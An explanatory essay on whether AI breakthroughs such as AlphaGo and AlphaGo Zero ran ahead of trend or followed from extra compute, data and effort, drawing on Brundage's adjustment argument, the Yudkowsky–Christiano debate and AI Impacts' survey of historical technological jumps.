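# Surprising AI breakthroughs: departures from trend, or jumps from new compute, data and effort?

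## What it means for a breakthrough to be on or off trend

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive systems the same test and plotting the scores against time. The scores usually climb fairly steadily. Now and then a system scores well above the earlier trend, and people call the result a breakthrough.

Suppose a program beats the world champion at a board game ten years earlier than most experts expected. AI research may have become more productive, in which case other results will probably come early too. Or a rich company may have put far more computers and people on the game than anyone had before, while the experts were picturing the old, small projects. In that case, the experts mostly misjudged how much money would be spent. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made this point about Google DeepMind's Go program in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*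 (2016), arguing that nobody can infer significant progress from a strong performance "without first adjusting for hardware, data, and effort".

Making that adjustment takes two trend lines. The raw trend plots past scores on some measure against time and extends them forward, with no account of what anyone spent to reach them. The input-adjusted trend is the score to expect at a given date for the compute, data and effort that a project actually used. (Compute is the field's word for the quantity of calculation.)

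If a surprising result lies on the raw trend, experts misjudged the trend or never plotted it, and the next system should arrive on the old schedule. If the result lies above the raw trend but on the input-adjusted one, extra compute, data or effort produced it early, and the pace from here depends on whether developers keep increasing those inputs. If it lies above both trends, the inputs don't fully explain it. The most likely explanation is a better method, and what to expect from the next system depends on whether that method was a single lucky find or the first of a series.

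A team that exactly matches the raw trend with a tenth of the usual compute has beaten the input-adjusted trend. This is easier to miss than the opposite case because the result itself is unsurprising.

### Inputs and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train one model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and training compute for the models that use the most has grown about fivefold a year. Developers also use compute to run finished systems, where using more can improve the answers, and to run experiments in search of better methods. Compute used for these experiments is called R&D compute.

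Data means the text, images and artificially generated material that a model learns from. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, though quality matters as well as quantity. Effort means the number and skill of the people working on a result, and it is the hardest input to measure. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggested counting research years adjusted for quality, and noted that modelers of other technologies have used funding as a proxy. He also proposed distinguishing several "states of the art". The best result on an ordinary home computer and the best on the world's largest cluster are different records, and a jump from one to the other need not involve any new idea.

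Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives better results from the same compute and data. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Researchers can combine this progress with growth in compute into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, a model trained with 10^25 operations, using methods eight times as efficient as those of a reference year, has an effective compute of 8 × 10^25 operations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, and estimates that effective compute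 grows roughly tenfold a year.

However, researchers do not observe algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, they typically estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth from the output that labour and capital do not explain. They therefore attribute the effect of any input they fail to count to better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also argues that much of the measured gain from better methods may depend on large amounts of compute, which makes the two harder to separate.

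### An invented example

In an invented example, a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and by another 5 points a year because algorithms improve. Compute normally grows tenfold every two years, which adds 5 points a year. The raw trend is therefore 10 points a year, half from compute and half from algorithms.

One laboratory then raises its compute a hundredfold in one year, and its score rises by 25 points. The raw trend predicted a rise of 10, so the result is 15 points above trend, or 1.5 years early at 10 points a year. But a hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, worth 20 points, and the year's ordinary algorithmic progress adds 5. The input-adjusted trend therefore predicts the full 25-point rise.

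If the laboratory had gained 35 points, the result would have been 2.5 years ahead of the raw trend, and 10 points would have remained after the adjustment. Algorithms normally add 5 points a year, so those 10 points equal two years of algorithmic progress at once.

All this depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, which can't be worked out from the raw trend alone. Suppose the true figure is 5 points, and algorithms contribute 7.5 points a year. The raw trend is still 10 points a year, with the same history of scores, but the laboratory's extra compute now accounts for only 10 of its 25 points, and ordinary algorithmic progress for 7.5. The remaining 7.5 points equal a full year of algorithmic progress and can't be explained by spending. Two analysts can therefore agree on every score and budget but disagree about whether the result was unusual, because they assume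 different values for the effect of compute.

### Level shifts and slope changes

How far a result lies above a trend is one matter, and what happens afterwards is another. A level shift is a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old pace. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace. Statisticians separate the two when they study what some intervention changed, and *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* gives the usual equation:

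Y = β0 + β1·t + β2·D + β3·(t − T)·D

Here Y is the outcome at time t, T is the moment of the interruption, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The old trend is β0 + β1·t, which the analyst extends past T for comparison. β2 is the level shift, and β3 is the change in slope. The first result after a jump gives no information about β3 because t − T is still zero, so estimating β3 requires results from later systems.

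After its 25-point gain, the laboratory in the invented example could resume growing its compute tenfold every two years from the new, higher base. Its score would then climb 10 points a year and stay 15 points above the old trend, which is a level shift. Alternatively, the laboratory may have used up its budget and have to wait three years, until ordinary growth would have brought it to the same compute anyway. Over those years it would gain 5 points a year from algorithms alone and end at 40 points, exactly where the old trend would have put it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the second possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. If the company used more compute than its own trend implied, later models may fall back to a slower pace.

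The laboratory might instead keep raising its compute tenfold every year. Its score would then rise by 15 points a year, changing the slope of the raw trend without departing from the input-adjusted one. Doubling algorithmic progress from 5 points a year to 10, with compute growing at its ordinary rate, would also produce 15 points a year. The two cases would look identical on a chart of scores, but after four years the laboratory that raised its compute tenfold each year would be using 10,000 times its original compute, and the one with faster algorithmic progress 100 times.

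A jump and a change of pace can also happen together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collected historical cases of sudden technological progress, found both in flight speed records. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set a record 19 years ahead of the old trend, and the yearly rise in records then went from 16 miles per hour to 129. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On three of four measures, these models showed a one-off jump and progress that was two to three times faster.

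### Three measures of ability

Elo ratings, which began in chess, suit games in which systems play one another. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d points higher is expected to score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and a 400-point lead about ten in eleven. The scale has no upper limit, so it can track programs after they surpass the best humans.

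Most AI tests have a maximum score, and once models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer distinguish them. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, fitting the formula to all the results together can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it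 does not assume any trend that appears in the scores.

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. A given gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. By Epoch AI's fit, the leading reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. One of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, was slightly above trend when it was released in April 2026. It scored 161.7 when the trend line was at 160.1, which put it 1.6 points high, or about six weeks early. The 90% prediction interval ran from 157.2 to 164.8, so a gap of that size is normal variation around the trend.

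The invented rule about compute and algorithms has a real counterpart on the unscaled version of this index, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 units and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ho and colleagues modelled capability as k·log(F) + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. With their average k, a tenfold rise in compute adds about 0.39 units. Better algorithms add about 0.3 of the roughly 0.55 units that the frontier gains each year, but their contribution could be as low as 0.1 units or as high as 0.5, which is between under a fifth of the progress and nearly all of it.

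*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the evaluation group METR updates as it tests new models, defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The horizon also does not carry over to other kinds of work.

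The time-horizon estimate for any one model is very rough, and the slope over many models is more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 came out at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts that its successor, Opus 4.6, arrived two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours. The long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months would have put it at about six and a half hours. Opus 4.6 therefore looked nearly six months early, but its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been on the old trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

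### What depends on the answer

In practice, the explanation for a breakthrough matters most for predicting how fast progress will continue. If scores rose because compute grew, their growth should slow when compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the link as strictly proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and a doubling that took four months takes eight. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, and concludes that progress could slow significantly once it has to depend on better methods. An analyst who attributes most of the gain to algorithms has less reason to expect a slowdown, but some methods help only in very large training runs, so a freeze on compute would hold those back too.

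The source of a gain also affects how much warning outsiders get. A company that wants a hundred times more compute needs money, chips and electricity, and outsiders can often see some of this being arranged. In the invented example, anyone who knew the laboratory's plans could have worked out the 25-point gain before training began. A better method may leave no such trace. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability, and traced part of the gap to techniques that companies keep to themselves. By the invented rule, a 61-fold difference is worth almost 18 points, or close to two years of the raw trend, and an outsider who knew only how much compute was used would not be able to predict it.

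The scores give a later and less certain signal. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a test for faster progress usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

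## AlphaGo and the case for adjusting a trend for hardware, data and effort

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more territory. A typical position allows a hundred or more moves, and a single stone can decide who owns a large area, so programs struggled for decades both to look ahead and to judge who was winning. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all five formal games it played in London against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap of extra stones at the start. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, along with a paper in *Nature*. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in Seoul.

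The president of the British Go Association called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage, writing before the Lee Sedol match, agreed that it was impressive but asked how much of the jump would remain after accounting for DeepMind's computers, training data and staff.

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Go ranks start at about 30 kyu for beginners and count down to 1 kyu as players improve. Strong amateurs then climb from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. The first Go program dates from 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs passed human beginners by 1987 and took about 30 more years to pass the best players. The early part of that record is mostly informed guesswork, because programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings.

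The record is better from the time programs began playing people on KGS, an online Go server that ranks both. By then the strongest programs used Monte Carlo tree search. In the simplest form of this method, the program plays thousands of random games from each possible move and picks the move with the best results. One such program, Zen, reached 1 dan on KGS in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. The Go player Chris Ball collected these ranks in a blog post, which Leitl (2012) forwarded to a mailing list as *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*. Ball noticed that Zen seemed to keep improving with more processor time, and speculated that the same version might become world champion with a few orders of magnitude more.

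Nobody did, and progress slowed. In early 2016 a stable 5-dan rank still put a program level with the best apart from AlphaGo, according to Tian and Zhu (2015) in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. Zen had reached that rank four years earlier. Tian and Zhu had just built a 5-dan program of their own, darkforest.

Darkforest relied on a neural network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. DeepMind had published a similar network in December 2014 that predicted the human move 55% of the time. Tian, at Facebook, and Zhu, at Rutgers University, trained theirs for about two weeks on four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most neural-network calculation. Their network was only about two percentage points more accurate, but it played far better. Choosing moves without any search, it won 73% of its games against Pachi, an open-source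 Monte Carlo program running 100,000 random games per move. DeepMind's 2014 network had won 11% against the same opponent.

The network alone held a 3-dan rank on KGS, and with tree search and 44 GPUs it reached 5 dan. A version with 64 GPUs came third in the January 2016 KGS tournament, and would have won if a timing bug had not made it lose a winning position against Zen. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly also using neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan that month. So small teams were already getting large gains from neural networks when DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

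### What DeepMind put in

AlphaGo combined tree search with a policy network, which suggested moves worth considering, and a value network, which estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained the program first on human games and then by having it play itself.

Earlier Go programs came from tiny teams with modest computers, so Brundage argued that a project of DeepMind's size was likely to beat their trend even with ordinary methods.

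For hardware, he relied on a scaling study in the *Nature* paper. DeepMind ran the same program on different numbers of processors, with two seconds per move, and estimated an Elo rating for each configuration.

| Set-up | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
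| Several machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Several machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Several machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Several machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, from amateur to professional strength. Brundage judged the smallest version only slightly better than Zen and Crazy Stone, the leading earlier programs, and he could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The version that beat Fan Hui used 176 GPUs. Going by DeepMind's ratings, Fan Hui might have won some or even all of his games against the single-machine version.

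Crazy Stone was rated about 1,900 on DeepMind's scale, some 1,240 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The smallest version of AlphaGo was about 280 points above Crazy Stone and 960 below the version that beat Fan Hui. By this rough count, hardware explains more than three-quarters of the jump.

But the count depends heavily on the version with one GPU. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, more than all the later additions combined. The one-GPU version had 48 CPUs waiting for a single GPU to run the networks, which probably limited its play, so its rating is a poor measure of how good the methods were. The version with eight GPUs still fitted in one machine and was rated almost 1,000 points above Crazy Stone. DeepMind's single-machine AlphaGo won all but one of about 500 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen.

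Darkforest is a better comparison because it also ran on GPUs. It used 44 of them to reach roughly the level of Zen and Crazy Stone, whereas AlphaGo beat those programs almost every time with eight. The comparison is inexact because Darkforest had far fewer CPUs, and Brundage would have liked to see both programs on equal hardware, but the difference in processors can't easily explain so wide a gap. He also noted that AlphaGo outperformed all the earlier Monte Carlo programs even without its own Monte Carlo component. He concluded that AlphaGo probably did improve on earlier programs at equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

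Brundage thought AlphaGo might have had an advantage because it learned from a large collection of games played on the KGS server, but he had not checked what its rivals used. Tian and Zhu, who built darkforest, had trained on about 145,000 games from the same server and on a separate collection of about 75,000 that included professional games. Training on human games may help explain why both programs improved on older ones, but it does not explain why AlphaGo was so much stronger than darkforest.

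AlphaGo took much more effort than darkforest, with between 15 and 20 people working on it compared with one or two. Some of the AlphaGo team, including David Silver and Aja Huang, already knew a great deal about Go programming. Brundage compared the project to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which also had a large team working on a single game. He would have found the result more significant if DeepMind had simply taken the general algorithm it used for Atari video games, applied it to Go and done equally well.

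Effort is harder to adjust for than hardware because researchers raise a program's score mainly by finding better methods. The value network was an algorithmic advance made by a large, expert team. AlphaGo was on the input-adjusted trend if a team like that should be expected to find something as good in about two years, and above the trend if most such teams would have failed. Nobody had data relating the size of a Go team to the strength of its program, so neither view could be checked.

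Brundage wrote that "whether AlphaGo deviated from the appropriately-adjusted trend isn't obvious". He accepted that the win might have come a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend. However, he thought that breakthroughs would keep looking more surprising than they should until people regularly forecast progress in each field for different levels of effort, data and hardware.

His argument also implies, less reassuringly, that if more hardware can take one program through most of the range of human skill, the size of a jump depends on when somebody decides to spend the money. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

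### What people had expected

In May 2014 *Wired* quoted Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, on when a machine would win without a handicap. He said "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about a year and a half later. People usually cite Coulom's guess as evidence that AlphaGo arrived a decade early.

Others had expected the win sooner. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Alex Champandard recalled a meeting of game-AI experts at about the same time, where most people agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. This was the closest to the kind of forecast Brundage wanted, because it considered the effect of more effort. But Brundage collected these examples after the win, and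 nobody had surveyed the experts systematically beforehand, so these few remembered conversations cannot establish what the field as a whole believed.

Hiroshi Yamashita instead extrapolated from data on computer Go, predicting in 2011 that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage judged that he was one year off. Grace dates the achievement to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, which would make Yamashita's prediction two years too early. Either way, it was much closer than Coulom's.

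The forecast's success is still only weak evidence that AlphaGo was on the raw trend, because progress did not follow the path the forecast assumed. Yamashita expected programs to keep improving at their 2011 pace. Instead they slowed down, and a jump in 2015 then brought them back to the level he had projected. Brundage acknowledged that anyone repeating the forecast in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date, though he doubted that it would have been ten years away.

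### The forecast for the Lee Sedol match

Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage also made his own extrapolation by plotting AlphaGo's Elo rating against its number of GPUs. DeepMind had measured those ratings with two seconds per move, but AlphaGo would have much longer against Lee. Brundage therefore treated longer thinking time as if it were more hardware and extended the trend to the equivalent of five minutes per move. This gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly the same as Lee's.

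Going from two seconds to five minutes multiplies the computation by 150, or a little over seven doublings. To climb from 3,168 to 3,500, AlphaGo had to gain about 46 points per doubling. It had averaged 54 points for each doubling of GPUs between 8 and 280, so the projection required only that similar returns continue at a higher level of play, though Brundage warned that they might not.

A rating equal to Lee's would have meant an even match. Brundage still gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, because he expected DeepMind to have improved the algorithms too and because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seemed so confident. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739. A player with that rating would be expected to win about four games in five against a player rated 3,500. AlphaGo did win four of its five games against Lee, but five games are far too few to confirm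 a rating.

The forecast was good, but the match did not test the idea behind it. In five months DeepMind had changed the program so much that the new version could give the old one a three-stone handicap. The new version ran on 48 of Google's neural-network chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with about as much computing power as the version that beat Fan Hui. Its rating was almost 600 points higher, and more computing power during play cannot account for much of that gain. Only a match played by the old program with more thinking time could have shown whether the line was right.

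### AlphaGo Zero

In 2016 DeepMind was already planning to train a version of AlphaGo without games played by humans. Brundage wrote that until it did, nobody could tell how much the program's performance depended on those games. Silver and Hassabis announced such a version in *AlphaGo Zero* (October 2017).

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played random moves at first. It played against itself, using tree search to find better moves than its neural network produced alone. The network learned to predict those moves and the winner of each game, and the improved network then guided the search in the next round of games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

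| Version | Date | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The hardware used during play can't explain these figures, because AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many chips as AlphaGo Lee and was rated 1,446 points higher. Adjusting for hardware makes the gain larger. At 54 points per doubling, cutting the chips to a twelfth should have lowered the rating by about 190 points. The expected drop could be larger, since *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reconstruction of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, found that doubling the search still added about 200 points for its final model. At that rate, the drop would have been about 700 points. AlphaGo Zero's rating was therefore roughly 1,600 to 2,200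 points above what we would expect from its playing hardware.

Silver and Hassabis credited the algorithm. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but the drop in hardware, which began before AlphaGo Zero, supports their claim. Okun reported from the 2017 match against Ke Jie that, according to Silver, the version playing there used a tenth of the computation of AlphaGo Lee.

AlphaGo Zero needed little hardware to play because DeepMind had used a great deal of compute to train it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, describes this as a comparison between the largest experiments of their times, with compute doubling every three and a half months in between. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend adjusted for playing hardware. It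 might have been much closer to a trend adjusted for training compute, but nobody had plotted Go ratings against training compute, so the distance is unknown.

AlphaGo Zero also changes the data explanation, because it showed that human games were not necessary for superhuman play. It learned from millions of games against itself, which took compute to produce, so DeepMind had replaced human data with compute. The original AlphaGo may still have depended on human games, since they gave it a decent starting point when nobody had shown how to reach that level from random play.

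Effort did not fall either. DeepMind credited 17 people with the work on AlphaGo Zero, including Fan Hui, and many of them had already spent years on the problem. The 2017 result therefore weakens Brundage's case for adjusting for human data and the hardware used during play, which are the easiest inputs to count. It does not weaken his case for adjusting for effort, and it gives a reason to adjust for training compute as well.

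### Choosing the trend after the event

One objection to Brundage's defence of the adjusted trend is that somebody who already knows the result can always find a trend that fits it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to advance in abrupt jumps, made this objection in a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress.

In the Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) transcript, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. A historian can list its technical forerunners, but they do not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He adds that "in hindsight somebody will always be able to draw a straight-line graph". Forecasters cannot use the right graph if it becomes clear only afterwards.

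Christiano replied that he would look at how fast Elo ratings rose with time or with spending on research and development. To predict AlphaGo Zero, he would use the relationship between ratings and spending to estimate the effect of moving from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. He thought most reasonable formulas would give roughly the right answer, but he had not fitted any of them, so he had not shown that the Go results followed such a trend. He also admitted that he did not know the history in much detail.

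Christiano's more general answer was to offer bets. Someone who believes in smooth trends should give higher odds than Yudkowsky that any particular trend will continue, and Christiano offered to do so on almost any subject Yudkowsky chose. Naming a trend in advance removes the advantage of hindsight, because the trend can still fail. The record in Go is mixed by that standard. Yamashita published his forecast in 2011, but Brundage singled it out in 2016, when he could see that it had come close. Brundage did draw his own trend line for the Lee Sedol match before it took place. But nobody, before or after AlphaGo, drew the trend line that matters most to his argument, which would relate effort to playing strength.

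Christiano also suggested looking at chess, and in a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky he asked whether neural networks that evaluate positions had produced a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked hard on it for decades, so a sudden jump would be harder to explain by earlier neglect. *performance trends in ai* (2017), which takes up Brundage's argument, put a deep-learning chess program at 2,412 Elo, about the level of ordinary programs from the late 1990s. By the end of that year, AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after less than a day of training in which DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games. Deep learning by itself had not been enough to overtake the older programs, but AlphaZero's result has the same ambiguity as the Go one, because a better method and a very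 large amount of compute arrived together.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if Christiano was right and Go ratings rose smoothly with spending, progress was sudden because DeepMind suddenly spent much more. A forecaster looking at earlier Go programs would still have been surprised. Christiano accepted that this can happen in a neglected field, where a newcomer can easily outspend everyone else, but he expected it to become rare in AI as companies invested heavily in every promising approach. Yudkowsky doubted that investors would know which approaches were promising. He pointed out that plenty of companies were spending billions on better software, but no other company had put a team of 15 people with Google's computers to work on a Go program. He thought that major advances often come from areas with so little funding, and gave the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor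 as examples.

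## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend, and what preceded the jumps

Yudkowsky's examples, the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, come from outside AI, where there is much more history to examine. Katja Grace and three colleagues at AI Impacts searched that history for sudden jumps, hoping to learn how likely they are in AI. They examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct, and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They measured each jump against the raw trend, without adjusting for spending, so each case has to be examined separately to see whether money or a new idea came first.

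### Finding and scoring the jumps

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, a bounty for good examples, and image searches for graphs with an abrupt rise. They then picked cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They have not examined, or not finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions. This sample contains far more jumps than a random one would, so the survey gives at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

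For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been rising, usually as the average gain per year between some earlier record and the latest one. They chose by judgement between a linear trend, which gains the same amount every year, and an exponential one, which gains the same percentage. They leaned towards exponential when in doubt. The size of a jump is then:

jump in years = (new value − expected value) / earlier gain per year

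The expected value is what the old trend would have reached by that date. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

The longest bridge span in the world was 577 feet in 1826 and 1,850 feet in 1929, an average gain of 12.36 feet a year. At that rate, the longest span in 1931 would have been about 1,875 feet. The George Washington Bridge, which opened that year, had a span of 3,501 feet. This was 1,626 feet above trend, a jump equal to 132 years of growth at the earlier rate.

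The researchers treated this trend as linear. On an exponential trend, with growth of about 1.1% a year, the record would have taken only another 54 years to reach 3,501 feet. Both readings of the data are reasonable, but the bridge counts as a jump of more than a century only on the linear one.

### Ten large jumps, or twenty-nine

| Date | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
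| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
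| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another five events clearly brought between ten and a hundred years of progress: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2, pellets fired into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa.

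AI Impacts calls these fifteen events robust, meaning that a researcher judged that the new record was well outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. Without that condition, the count rises to 63 events that jumped at least ten years ahead of trend, including 29 that jumped more than a century ahead.

The Washington Monument shows why the condition is needed. When builders completed it in 1884, it was only about nine metres taller than the previous record, set by Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. That increase scored as a jump of 106 years because the height record had risen so slowly since prehistory.

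The judgement can also be generous. For example, the trend before the Pyramid of Djoser is based on two earlier structures, 5 and 13 metres tall, built several thousand years apart.

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. On average, such jumps made up 1.4% of the new records in a trend but 14% of its total progress.

Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in those closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. The 16 single-feature trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting those that were not robust, while the other six had 0.3 each. This may be because few people try to maximise a single feature, so somebody who does can get well ahead of the trend. That would fit Christiano's expectation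 that money causes sudden jumps mainly in neglected areas. However, the single-feature trends include four overlapping measures of height and three of speed across the Atlantic, so one event could count several times.

Only two of the trends, chess programs and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more, although AlexNet was a few years ahead of the previous results in its image-recognition competition. Ten years is a very demanding threshold in such a fast-moving field, and the image-recognition trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

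### What came before the jumps

Nuclear weapons resulted from a new physical principle, followed by exceptional spending. After about a thousand years of slow improvement, the best chemical explosives were less than twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States then spent the equivalent of about $23 billion in 2018 money on the Manhattan Project. The first bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as their weight in TNT. No amount of spending would have produced this jump with chemical explosives, because chemical reactions release far too little energy, so adjusting for spending would not remove it. Without the money, though, the jump would have come later. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, which made it hard to get there through small, cheap improvements.

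High-temperature superconductors also began with a discovery. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found it at around that limit in an unexpected kind of ceramic, and a year later a related material, YBCO, superconducted at up to 93 kelvin. Research on these ceramics surged after the first discovery, so the extra effort does not explain how the field began, though it may explain why the larger jump came so soon afterwards.

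The *Great Eastern* is the clearest case of someone deciding to build on a much larger scale. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship to carry passengers to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. No particular discovery seems to have prompted it. The expected passenger demand never appeared, and the ship ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it. It later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

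The George Washington Bridge combined a new idea with an unusually strong reason to spend money. A new theory of bridge design let the engineers make the deck much thinner for its length and leave out the usual stiffening trusses. The crossing was also exceptionally valuable, and by 2016 the bridge carried more motor vehicles than any other in the world. There are no figures for how much each factor contributed to the extra length.

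The flight and missile records jumped for a different reason. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. It could not cross an ocean, so it did not affect the transatlantic record. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes gained speed and range. When a modified wartime bomber made the crossing in 1919, at about four times the speed of the best liner, the record reflected all those years of speed gains at once.

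Missiles had to produce an even larger jump in transatlantic speed, because an unpowered projectile needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and the fastest aircraft in the record flew at 288 knots. Past transatlantic speeds gave no warning of this jump, but anyone following the range of rockets could have predicted that it would come as soon as a rocket could cross the ocean.

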